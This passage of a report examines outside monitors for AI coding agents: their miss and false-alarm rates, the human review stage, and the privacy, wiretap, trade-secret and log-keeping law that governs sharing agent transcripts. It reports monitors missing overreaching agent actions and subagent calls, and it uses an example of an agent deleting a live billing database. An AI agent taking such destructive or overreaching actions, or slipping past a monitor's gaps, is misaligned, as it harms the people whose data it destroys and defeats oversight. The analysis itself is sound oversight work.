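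$$\frac{0.93 \times 100}{0.93 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real, because harmless actions are much more common. In practice, the number of false alarms may be far lower. Apollo Research reports that Watcher blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions in everyday use, or at most about 1,000 alerts here. Watcher also blocked none of the harmless calls in Apollo's test, but the whole test contained only 1,965 calls, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%, or 1,500 per million.

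A provider can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. The first stage of auto mode's monitor, used alone, missed 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage raised misses to 17% and cut false alarms to 0.4%. At these rates, a million harmless actions would lead to 85,000 interruptions with the first stage alone and 4,000 with both. A careful provider could reasonably choose to use both stages, knowing that the monitor would miss more real cases.

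A miss therefore does not by itself show that the provider was careless. If misses are independent, a monitor with a 93% catch rate has a 52% chance of missing at least one of ten dangerous actions, and will almost certainly miss at least one of 100. Suppose one provider in ten is careless and misses 20% of dangerous actions, while the others miss 7%. After a single miss, the probability that the provider is careless rises from 10% to about 24%. The legal standard of care concerns the provider's precautions, so a customer would need evidence about those, such as a known fault that the provider left unfixed.

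Apollo's advertised 93% covers actions rated 8 to 10, and Watcher flagged every test case rated 9 or 10. The deletion in the billing session would be a 9, so missing it would be surprising if the monitor had enough information to tell that the database was live. The 93% excludes actions rated 4 to 7, such as overwriting a shared branch of code, which is a 7. A customer could not use the figure to estimate how often Watcher would miss such an overwrite.

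### What people add after an alert

When a monitor only raises alerts, a person still has to read them and act. If each of 10,000 alerts took two minutes, reviewing them would take 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. Reviewers with that workload may dismiss a real alert or reach it too late to prevent harm.

GovAI found that published figures leave out much of this stage. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many flagged transcripts pass later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which would not be very impressive if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies also publish how often reviewers escalate a synthetic attack and how long detection takes.

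Losses at each stage compound. If a monitor sees 95% of sessions, flags 93% of the dangerous ones it sees, and reviewers escalate 80% of those, the company acts on about 71% of dangerous sessions. A company can't assume its monitor sees that many. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls by subagents.

An inattentive person may add little to an automated monitor. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. However, the testers were answering routine prompts, and a security analyst with time to think about a flagged transcript could do much better. In ordinary use, people who approve nearly every permission prompt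 still reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they pay more attention when asked less often.

### Sellers' figures and a customer's own sessions

A monitor's catch rate depends heavily on the test. In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review denied about 90% of overreaching actions. When Yang and colleagues tested it in Codex, it approved 78 of 84 such actions, a miss rate of 93%. On the same benchmark, Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24. The benchmark deliberately leaves the limits of each request vague, so these results don't show that either company's figures are false. But a customer whose developers write vague requests may get much worse results than the seller advertises.

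Even an honest seller also makes many choices that can make its figures look better. Apollo Research chose Watcher's models and thresholds using the same evaluations it reports results on, which tends to inflate those results. It built the dangerous cases by inserting failures into sessions from its own staff and a public collection, and used AI models to label most of them. It also measured the 93% using GPT-5.6 Luna for the first sorting, and has since replaced that model in Watcher.

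A customer cannot easily estimate a monitor's detection rate from real incidents, because it does not know how many dangerous actions passed unnoticed. It can get a better estimate by inserting simulated dangerous actions into recordings of its own sessions and counting how many the monitor flags. With 50 such actions, a monitor that catches 93% would miss three or four on average, and one that catches 80% would miss ten. Running the monitor on an ordinary week's work would show how many false alarms to expect.

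## Privacy law on sharing agent logs with an outside monitor

The transcript of the billing session contains personal data about the developer and about the client whose details the agent looked up. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both people's data. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and it still matches the EU's on most points relevant here. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the main risks there come from wiretap statutes and from rules on particular kinds of data, such as health records.

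### Who answers for the data

Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The software company in the example chose to keep its clients' billing details, to give an agent access to them and to hire a monitor, so it is the controller. Under Apollo Research's terms, the customer is likewise the controller of the personal data in its sessions, and Apollo is the processor. If the company hosts Watcher itself and shares no sessions with Apollo, Apollo is not a processor of that data.

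A contract alone cannot settle who is the controller and who is the processor, because regulators look at who makes the decisions in practice. According to the law blog Privacy World's summary of the official guidance, the controller decides which data to use, whose data to use, who may see it and when to delete it, while the processor may choose practical matters such as software and security measures. A monitoring provider can therefore choose how to score a command, but if it decides on its own to keep transcripts for five years, it is making a decision that belongs to the controller.

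Many software companies hold personal data for clients, who are its controllers. PocketOS holds reservations for car rental firms, and those firms decide what to collect from travellers, so PocketOS is probably their processor. Any monitoring provider that PocketOS hired would then be a sub-processor. Under Article 28, PocketOS would need the rental firms' authorisation before sending the provider a transcript that contains a reservation. A general authorisation is enough if PocketOS tells the firms about each new sub-processor and lets them object. A company in this position should check its client contracts before it installs a monitor.

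### The lawful basis and how much to send

A controller needs one of six lawful bases for using personal data. The most natural one here is legitimate interests. It requires that the controller has a genuine interest, that the processing is necessary to serve it, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble names network and information security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Stopping an agent from deleting a live database fits that description well. Consent is a poor alternative, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely and nobody has asked the client for consent.

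A customer will find it harder to show that each part of the transcript is necessary. Article 5 limits personal data to what the purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. Anthropic's monitor works without tool results, and Apollo found that removing them reduced accuracy only slightly, so a customer that sends every result to an outside provider should be able to explain why. The customer could cite Yang and colleagues' finding that tool results help a model apply a written rule. That would support sending results when they help to judge a dangerous command, but it is a weaker argument for storing all of them.

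There seems to be no reported European ruling on how much of an agent's transcript a monitor may read, so applying the settled general principles to agents is a matter of judgment. The law is clearer on storage, because Article 5 of the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Self-hosted Watcher keeps sessions indefinitely by default, which a European customer will find hard to justify.

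Before monitoring starts, the customer will usually have to write a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR requires when processing is likely to create a high risk. Regulators' guidance treats systematic monitoring, employees' dependence on their employer and the use of new technology as signs of high risk, and two of these are normally enough to require an assessment. Apollo offers to help with these assessments but charges for its time.

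### What the contract has to cover

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between controller and processor that limits the processor to documented instructions, binds its staff to confidentiality, requires suitable security and controls the use of sub-processors. The processor must also agree to help with breaches and with people's requests about their data, to delete or return the data when the service ends, and to allow audits. According to AKD's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR*, European regulators expect the contract to specify in concrete terms how the processor will do all this, not just repeat the regulation.

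Apollo's data processing terms include a checklist of the kinds of personal data that Apollo expects to handle. The ticked items include names, email addresses, job titles, device identifiers and customer service records. Bank details and purchase history are not ticked, although a billing database could easily contain both. The customer and Apollo can update the list by written agreement. The terms define data protection law as UK law alone, so a customer in Germany would want them to name the EU GDPR too.

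The customer has little control over which sub-processors read its transcripts. It has seven days to object to a new one, on reasonable data protection grounds. If the customer and Apollo cannot agree, Apollo may drop the sub-processor, keep the customer's data away from it, or end the service. The customer also guarantees that it has given all the notices and holds all the rights that the law requires, and it must indemnify Apollo against third-party claims if this is untrue. A customer that has never told its clients that outside parties receive their data cannot safely give this guarantee.

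### When the provider uses the logs for itself

A provider is most likely to stop being only a processor when it uses customers' logs to improve its monitor. Under Article 28(10), a processor that sets its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing. Privacy World notes that processors often overlook this rule when they use personal data for research and development. The new controller needs its own lawful basis, must normally tell people how it uses their data, and must answer their requests. The original controller also needs a justification for sharing the data for that purpose.

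Under its terms, Apollo acts as an independent controller for data about how people use Watcher, and for personal data that it processes to produce de-identified data from customers' material. It may use the de-identified data to improve its monitoring and grading. Another clause lets Apollo use customers' data to "improve, develop and protect" its services, unless the customer's plan provides otherwise. In the data processing terms, however, Apollo promises to act only on the customer's documented instructions, and those instructions consist largely of the terms themselves.

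It is unclear whether Apollo would be following an instruction or pursuing its own purpose if it tuned its grader on an identifiable transcript. A regulator would probably care more about who benefits and who decides than about the wording. A customer that wants to prevent this should ask for a clause forbidding it.

Privacy questions remain even if the provider removes names from the logs before sharing them, because removing the names involves processing personal data. Participants at an EDPB stakeholder event debated whether anonymising data needs its own legal basis, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

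### Whether coded data is still personal data

Suppose the billing company replaces every name and email address in the transcript with a code before sending it, and keeps the key to itself. This is called pseudonymisation. If the coded transcript were no longer personal data for the provider, most of the GDPR would not apply to the provider's handling of it.

The EU Court of Justice considered a similar question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments in pseudonymised form to Deloitte, which was carrying out a valuation. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte might receive their comments. The European Data Protection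 Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned the lower court's ruling and sent the case back. It held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) adds that, for the data not to be personal for Deloitte, the recipient in this case, Deloitte must not have been able to reverse the pseudonymisation. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data. That duty arises when the controller collects the data, so the court assessed it from the SRB's perspective, regardless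 of whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

The same duty to inform applies to the billing company. Because it can identify its own clients, it must tell them who receives their data, even if the provider sees only codes. The law allows it to name categories of recipients in its privacy notice. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, but the relevant definitions match those in the GDPR.

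The more favorable part of the ruling probably does not help a monitoring provider. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the draft, anyone who processes data on a controller's behalf has to assess whether it is personal from the controller's perspective. In one example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The records are personal data for the agency too, because the retailer can identify the customers. A monitoring provider that works on its customer's instructions is in the same position as the agency.

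The draft contrasts the agency with a research institute that receives coded patient records from a hospital, acts independently and never returns the data. The institute may judge the data from its own perspective. A monitoring provider would have to act independently of its customer to benefit from the ruling in the same way, and a company is unlikely to want that from a firm that reads its transcripts.

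Even if the provider is independent, the EDPB considers the data personal, both for the transfer and for the provider, when the provider is likely to pass it to someone who might be able to identify the people in it. A contract clause that forbids re-identification also carries less weight than a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. The EDPB accepts such clauses only as a supplement to technical measures.

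Transcripts are also difficult to anonymise. They contain file paths, code comments, timestamps and the developer's writing style, which together can single out one person. Under the draft, a whole set of transcripts counts as personal data if even a few people in it remain identifiable. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, raise a similar concern about attacks that re-identify people in pseudonymised monitoring data.

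The Court of Justice has settled that the same data can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The rule for processors rests on the regulators' reading of the GDPR's purpose, in a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026. A court could disagree with that reading. UK courts may take the Court of Justice's judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

The GDPR's definition of personal data now looks less likely to change than it did a year ago. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep the present definition and add wording on pseudonymisation instead. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so negotiations on the final text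 could not begin.

### Health data and transfers abroad

Article 9 of the GDPR requires a second justification for using data about health, religion, trade union membership and a few other subjects, and legitimate interests does not qualify. The Court of Justice reads these categories broadly, and in 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even if the medicines don't require a prescription. If the software company's client were a pharmacy's customer, the double charge itself might reveal something about that person's health.

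Apollo's terms bar customers from sharing sensitive data without Apollo's written consent and make customers solely responsible for personal data they had no right to disclose. A clinic whose agent retrieves patients' records could therefore breach those terms, and possibly the law, by sharing its logs. The Digital Omnibus might eventually ease this problem. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states support an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems, with added safeguards.

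Apollo lists all three AI companies that provide the scoring models as being in the United States, so using these models also raises the issue of international data transfers. Personal data may leave the EU or the UK only under an approved mechanism, such as an official finding that the destination protects data adequately or standard contract clauses that bind the recipient. If a German customer uses hosted Watcher, the data goes first to London and then to the United States. Apollo's list describes London as being in the EU, probably because Amazon's label for that data centre region begins with "eu". London is legally outside the EU, but the European Commission has found UK protection adequate. For the transfer from London to the United States, Apollo promises to use a mechanism that UK law recognises.

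A customer that self-hosts Watcher sends the data to the AI companies, so it has to arrange the transfer itself. If the AI company has certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, the customer can rely on that certification. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, but the challenger appealed, so a cautious customer would also keep the standard contractual clauses in place.

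### Breaches and compensation

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach covers security failures that accidentally destroy personal data, as well as leaks. If the agent deletes the live billing database, the company may have a reportable breach even though no outsider saw the data. It has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. That exception might apply if the company has a recent backup. The 72 hours could start when the monitor sends an alert, so a company may lose some of that time if its alerts go to a Slack channel that nobody reads.

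If the breach happens at the provider, the provider must tell the customer without undue delay, and the customer then notifies the regulator. Apollo promises to do this and asks to see the customer's proposed notices in advance, subject to any legal deadline. A stolen transcript can lead to a second breach, because it may contain a password that still opens a database. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Digital Omnibus would require reports only for breaches that pose a high risk to people, but the current rule applies until the negotiations end.

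Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage from an infringement can claim compensation from the controller or the processor. A processor is liable only if it broke a GDPR duty specific to processors or went outside the controller's lawful instructions. When both are responsible for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from either, which can then seek a share from the other. A liability cap between the customer and the provider doesn't bind the client, who never agreed to it.

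The Court of Justice held in 2023 that claimants must prove some damage, however minor. Later that year it held that fear of misuse after a leak can count as damage. A client whose email address leaked from the provider's servers could therefore bring a small claim, and claims from thousands of such clients could add up to a large sum.

A client who lost records because the monitor missed the deletion would have a harder case against the provider. The provider must protect the data it handles, but the lost records were in the customer's own database. Unless the provider had ignored an instruction, the client would probably have to claim against the customer for inadequate security and leave the customer to recover the loss under its contract with the provider.

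### Employees under observation

The developer appears in every transcript, and clients appear in some. A transcript is mainly about code, but the EDPB's draft explains why it still relates to the person who produced it. For example, a car's service record becomes data about the mechanic if somebody uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes also relates to the drivers, because it shows when they take breaks.

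An employer has to keep the monitoring proportionate and tell its developers what the monitor records, why, who receives it and for how long. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), in which an employer read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings also bind the UK, found that the national courts had not protected the engineer properly. It told courts to examine whether the employer gave advance notice, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, and whether something less intrusive would have worked.

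By those criteria, holding a dangerous command for a few seconds is easy to defend. Letting managers browse whole conversations is much harder to defend, so Watcher's option to require approval for access to a single session would help an employer's case. The reports of when a laptop sleeps and wakes are also harder to justify, since they do little to stop an agent from deleting a database. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a property company €40,000 for excessive surveillance, which included software that measured employees' inactivity and took regular screenshots. Watcher takes no screenshots, but an employer that used its reports to measure working hours would face some of the same objections.

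In some countries, employees' representatives have a say before monitoring begins. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce a technical system that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The labour courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A monitor that stores transcripts under developers' names closely fits this description. In 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court held that agreement was not required where employees used ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed.

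The Court of Justice held in December 2024 that agreements with works councils must still meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that judges can review them fully. British employers need no equivalent agreement, although the UK regulator encourages them in its guidance to seek workers' views.

Developers can also request a copy of their personal data, which would normally include much of their transcripts. The Digital Omnibus may weaken this right. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reported on a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Omnibus would reduce workers' data rights. Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights at work. The member states' version of the Omnibus would make it easier for organisations to deal with requests that are "unfounded or excessive", and the effect on employees will depend on the final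 wording.

### Wiretap claims in the United States

American plaintiffs have used old laws against telephone tapping to sue software vendors. The most important is section 631(a) of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). Among other things, it prohibits reading a communication in transit, or trying to learn its contents, without the consent of all parties. A person can claim $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss, so 1,000 monitored conversations could lead to a claim of $5 million.

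A party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so these cases often depend on whether a vendor is a separate listener or part of one party's equipment. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA litigation and the technological capability to violate California's privacy laws* describes two tests. Under the extension test, the vendor is an outsider only if it used the data for its own purposes, while under the capability test, being able to do so is enough. National Law Review likens a vendor that only stores a recording for its client to analyse to a tape recorder.

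In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies' customer service centres sued Google over an AI product that listened to the calls. Google argued that it did not train its models on the calls without its business customers' consent. In February 2025, a federal judge in California chose the capability test and let the case proceed. According to Goodwin's *AI voice products subject to California Invasion of Privacy claims* (2025), the judge found it sufficient that Google allegedly could use the data, whether or not it did. At this early stage, judges take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling didn't establish that Google had broken the law.

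The billing session carries less risk than those phone calls. The developer is typing to an agent that the employer provides, and the employer can obtain the developer's consent through a clear notice. The client whose details appear in the query result is not part of the conversation. But if the same company used an agent to chat with its clients and sent the chats to an outside monitor in real time, the monitoring provider would be in much the same position as Google. The company would need to tell clients about the monitoring at the start of the chat and obtain their consent.

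Apollo's right to use de-identified data to improve its grading would help a plaintiff under the capability test, and perhaps under the extension test. Self-hosting removes Apollo as a possible listener, but the AI companies that score the session still receive it. They may have promised not to train on customers' data, but Google relied on a similar limit without success. Under both *Ambriz* and the EDPB's draft guidance, a provider is safer if it is technically unable to use or identify the data than if it has only promised not to.

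Later rulings have made such claims harder to bring in federal court, where plaintiffs must show a concrete injury. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a federal appeals court dismissed a case about software that recorded a visitor's activity on a shopping website, because the visitor had not shown such an injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that this could end the use of the capability test if judges see no real difference between recording a website visit and transcribing a call. Judges have a reason to distinguish the two, because a phone call can contain far more private information.

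In July 2026 another federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to Google's Gemini assistant. Inside Class Actions reports that the plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* described what Gemini could do with their messages but offered no facts showing that it had accessed or used them. The judge held that this capability alone was not a concrete injury. The concrete injury requirement comes from the federal constitution, so plaintiffs may still try California's own courts.

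Judges have also read the words "in transit" narrowly. Duane Morris' *California federal court narrows CIPA in transit liability* (2025) describes *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, in which the judge did so partly because of the harsh penalties, and urged the legislature to modernise the law. Google won on the same issue in September 2026, according to MLex's *US judge rules in favor of Google on CIPA claims* (2026). On this reading, a monitor that reviews a stored transcript an hour later probably falls outside section 631(a), while one that reads messages as they pass faces a greater risk of liability. Under European law, however, storing the transcript for later review adds to the customer's duties.

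The trend is not uniform. National Law Review's *Cross Site Tracking Survives* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge allowed claims against the advertising company OpenX to continue under both section 631(a) and the federal wiretap statute. The federal statute is easier for an employer to satisfy because it normally requires only one party's consent. The judge also allowed a claim under California's rule on pen registers, devices that record whom someone contacts but not what they say. A provider that collects only metadata may therefore still face legal risk in California. Most of these decisions come from individual trial judges, who do not bind one another, so the law could be different in a year.

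### Health records in the United States

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, most other health care providers and health insurers to sign a business associate agreement with any outside company that handles identifiable patient information on their behalf. The agreement limits how the company may use the information and requires it to protect the information and report breaches. The company needs similar agreements with its subcontractors.

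A hospital whose agents might put patient records in a transcript would therefore need an agreement with the monitoring provider, and the provider would need one with each AI company that scores the session. If the hospital hosted the monitor itself, it would need agreements directly with the AI companies.

Encryption does not remove this requirement. Under the US health department's guidance, a cloud company is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. This is stricter than the European position after *EDPS v SRB*, where an independent recipient that can't identify anyone may fall outside data protection law.

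De-identification takes data outside HIPAA's privacy rules. Rijo (2026) observes in *Explaining de-identification* that its purpose is more legal than technical. A hospital can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses and most dates, provided it knows of no way to identify patients from what remains. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. Software can remove the listed identifiers fairly reliably from a database table, but they are harder to catch in a transcript, which may mention a patient in an error message or a developer's prompt. A monitoring provider may de-identify the data for its own use only if its agreement with the hospital allows this.

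### The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs

Privacy law pushes companies to keep fewer logs for less time, but the EU AI Act will require some of them to keep more. Under Article 12, developers must build high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the developer and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

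These duties do not yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before the original deadline in August. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

An agent that repairs billing software would not normally be high-risk, a category that covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the evaluation of workers. A monitor that only checks for dangerous commands should also fall outside the category, but it could become high-risk if an employer used the reports to rate its developers' performance. The duties to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents are separate from log-keeping and matter more for liability.

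Even for a high-risk agent, Article 12 requires only a log of events that help people identify risks and follow how the system operates, not a full transcript. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) goes much further, proposing session logs as complete as the agent's software can make them and a signed statement naming an accountable person by login or email address. These records would help an investigator reconstruct a deletion, but they would also preserve the client's details and link the developer's name to the session.

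A company can meet the AI Act's six-month minimum by keeping logs on its own servers, so the Act gives it no reason to send them to a monitoring provider. If Apollo held the only copy, the company would have to export it before leaving, because Apollo deletes customers' personal data once the service ends.

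## Trade secrets, export controls and security clearances

Privacy law protects the client's email address in the billing session, but not the billing module, which contains no personal data and may be worth far more to a competitor. The company can protect the module as a trade secret only if it keeps the code secret, so it needs to know whether it can show the code to a monitoring provider without losing that protection. Companies that work for the US government face stricter rules, under which sending a file to the wrong company can be illegal even if nobody misuses it.

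### What counts as a trade secret

The federal definition of a trade secret in the U.S. Code (2021) covers almost any business or technical information, including program code. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, lists actual secrecy as a separate requirement.

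The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses a definition with nearly the same three parts. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The UK adopted this definition in 2018, and English courts also enforce an older duty of confidence against people who receive information they know to be confidential.

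The billing module would probably qualify as a trade secret if it contains a pricing method that a competitor couldn't easily work out. A routine that connects to a database probably wouldn't, because any programmer could write one. American courts have disagreed about whether a password can be a trade secret, since its value lies mostly in what it gives access to.

### Sharing a secret with a supplier

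The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the right to it. Sharing the secret with a supplier that has such a duty is usually safe. In *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek* (1986), a company had shown its modified furnace to another furnace maker, which it hoped would build a second one. A federal appeals court held that this limited disclosure, made for business reasons, did not destroy the secret.

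*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991) is closer to a monitoring provider's position. Rockwell gave drawings of printing press parts to outside machine shops that made the parts. The shops had signed confidentiality agreements, but Rockwell let many of them keep the drawings after finishing the work. A competitor obtained some of the drawings and Rockwell sued, but the trial judge dismissed the claim, ruling that Rockwell's precautions had been too lax. The appeals court revived it, reasoning that stricter controls would have cost money and slowed production, and that a jury should weigh those drawbacks against the benefits.

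A company can therefore use an outside monitor and still argue that it took reasonable measures. It would have more trouble explaining why it sent the provider material that the monitor didn't need and that the company could easily have left out.

Trade secret protection can also depend on the terms of the confidentiality agreement. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), the agreement protected information Convolve disclosed in meetings only if Convolve confirmed in writing within 20 days that it was confidential. Convolve failed to do this for the disputed disclosures, and a federal appeals court held that it had lost trade secret protection for them. A monitor may receive thousands of tool results a day, too many to label individually, so the agreement should cover every transcript automatically.

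### Confidentiality terms, access and deletion

The monitoring provider Apollo Research promises in its published terms to take reasonable steps to protect customers' confidential information, but the terms don't define what is confidential. Another provider, the American company White Circle, checks AI prompts and outputs against a customer's policies. Its terms of service (2026) cover anything the customer labels confidential and anything a reasonable person would recognise as confidential, which would probably include source code.

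Both companies limit access to people who need the information. White Circle also requires its staff and contractors to have signed agreements at least as strict as its own terms. This makes a leak less likely and gives the owner evidence that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, especially if the provider logs who opened each transcript. The customer has to limit access among its own staff too. If an alert quotes code from the billing module in a Slack channel that all employees can read, a competitor's lawyer could argue that the customer didn't treat the code as secret.

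Confidentiality should also continue after the contract ends. In *ECT International v. Zwerlein* (1999), a Wisconsin court held that an employer that bound a departing employee to secrecy for only one year had shown it no longer needed secrecy after that. The confidentiality terms of both Apollo and White Circle have no end date, which is common between businesses. German courts are stricter about employment contracts. In 2024, the Federal Labour Court refused to enforce a standard clause that bound an employee to permanent silence about all of the employer's internal affairs.

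Apollo's deletion promise covers only personal data, so it might not apply to a source file that names nobody. Apollo's general terms also let the company keep using customers' data for "a reasonable period of time" after the service ends. White Circle promises to return or destroy all confidential information promptly, but only where this is "commercially feasible", and it can keep archived messages. A customer with valuable code should ask for a fixed deletion date that covers the whole transcript, including backups and the graders' explanations.

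As the *Rockwell* case suggests, a supplier's leftover copies don't automatically end trade secret protection. But each copy makes a leak more likely, and a court can't make published code secret again. The owner can then sue whoever stole it, and perhaps the provider, though the provider's contract may limit what the owner can recover.

### Code that belongs to someone else

The billing company may have built its module on software licensed from a supplier, or it may hold a client's code under a confidentiality agreement. Either way, it needs to check who else the license or agreement allows to see the code. Many agreements allow access for contractors who have a need to know and accept equally strict terms. A monitoring provider may count as a contractor, but the AI companies that score the sessions receive the code through the provider, and an older agreement is unlikely to mention them.

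An outside contractor that misuses licensed code can face large damages. The insurer Transamerica licensed software from Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) on terms that let outside contractors use it only for Transamerica's benefit. Transamerica outsourced work to Tata Consultancy Services, which gained access to the software, and CSC accused Tata of using the code to develop a competing product. In 2024, a federal judge in Texas ordered Tata to pay about $194 million, including interest, and an appeals court upheld the damages in 2025. A monitoring provider that used a licensed program to improve its own product could face a similar claim, and the customer that gave it access could face a claim for breaking the licence.

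Providers' terms place this risk on the customer. Apollo's clause on data that a customer had no right to disclose appears to cover a client's code as well as personal data. White Circle requires customers to promise that its use of their material won't breach any agreement with a third party, and to cover its costs if someone sues for intellectual property infringement over that material.

The company should check its agreements before it gives an agent access to the code, because the agent's model developer receives the code first. An agreement that rules out a monitoring provider may also rule out the agent. If the agreement permits only the agent, the company can exclude the code's directory from Watcher's uploads. The company should also confirm that the scoring requests leave the code out, because those go to the AI companies separately.

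### Court orders for stored logs

A confidentiality agreement doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its records. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents that the other controls, even if a supplier stores them, and can subpoena the supplier directly. The judge can restrict access to trade secrets, for example to the lawyers and their experts.

The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows how many AI logs such an order can cover. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. Law360 reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June despite OpenAI's concerns about users' privacy. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

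The order covered customers who used OpenAI's models through its API, unless they had zero data retention. Self-hosted Watcher sends its scoring requests through an API of this kind. A customer without zero data retention could therefore have set Watcher to delete sessions after seven days, while OpenAI had to keep the excerpts its models had scored because of a lawsuit unrelated to the customer.

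The newspapers then asked for the logs themselves. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI had drawn them at random from two years of use, excluding its business and API customers. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the newspapers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims.

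OpenAI offered to search the logs and produce only conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Judge Wang rejected this offer and Judge Stein upheld the decision, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Berg (2026) dates Judge Stein's ruling to 5 January in *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*. Two months later, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

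This dispute centred on the company's own outputs, so a judge might demand much less from a monitoring provider that is not a party to the case. But the court did not accept a narrower request even with names removed, and removing names would do little to protect a transcript whose value lies in the code.

A customer should also find out whether its provider will warn it about a court order to disclose its data. White Circle promises written notice so that the customer can contest the disclosure. Apollo's terms allow disclosure to legal or regulatory authorities when the law requires it, but don't commit Apollo to warning the customer. A customer that hosts the transcripts itself will usually receive the demand directly and can object to it. It will also have to preserve evidence. For example, once the billing company expects a lawsuit over its deleted database, it must stop any automatic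 deletion of that session's transcript.

### Clearances for classified work

A contractor doing government work can't decide for itself which disclosures are reasonable. The strictest US rules cover classified information, which the government grades as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Under 32 CFR Part 117, a person needs a personnel clearance at the right level to see this information, and the company needs a facility clearance, a government finding that it can be trusted with such information.

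A company can get a facility clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for particular work that requires access to classified information. The company must have been formed under US law and be located in the United States, and its senior managers need clearances too. If foreigners own or influence the company, it also needs a government-approved plan to keep them away from classified information. The American subsidiary of the British arms company BAE Systems works under such an arrangement.

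Employees must normally be US citizens to hold a clearance. Part 117 allows non-citizens limited access in rare cases, when they have a special skill that is urgently needed for the work.

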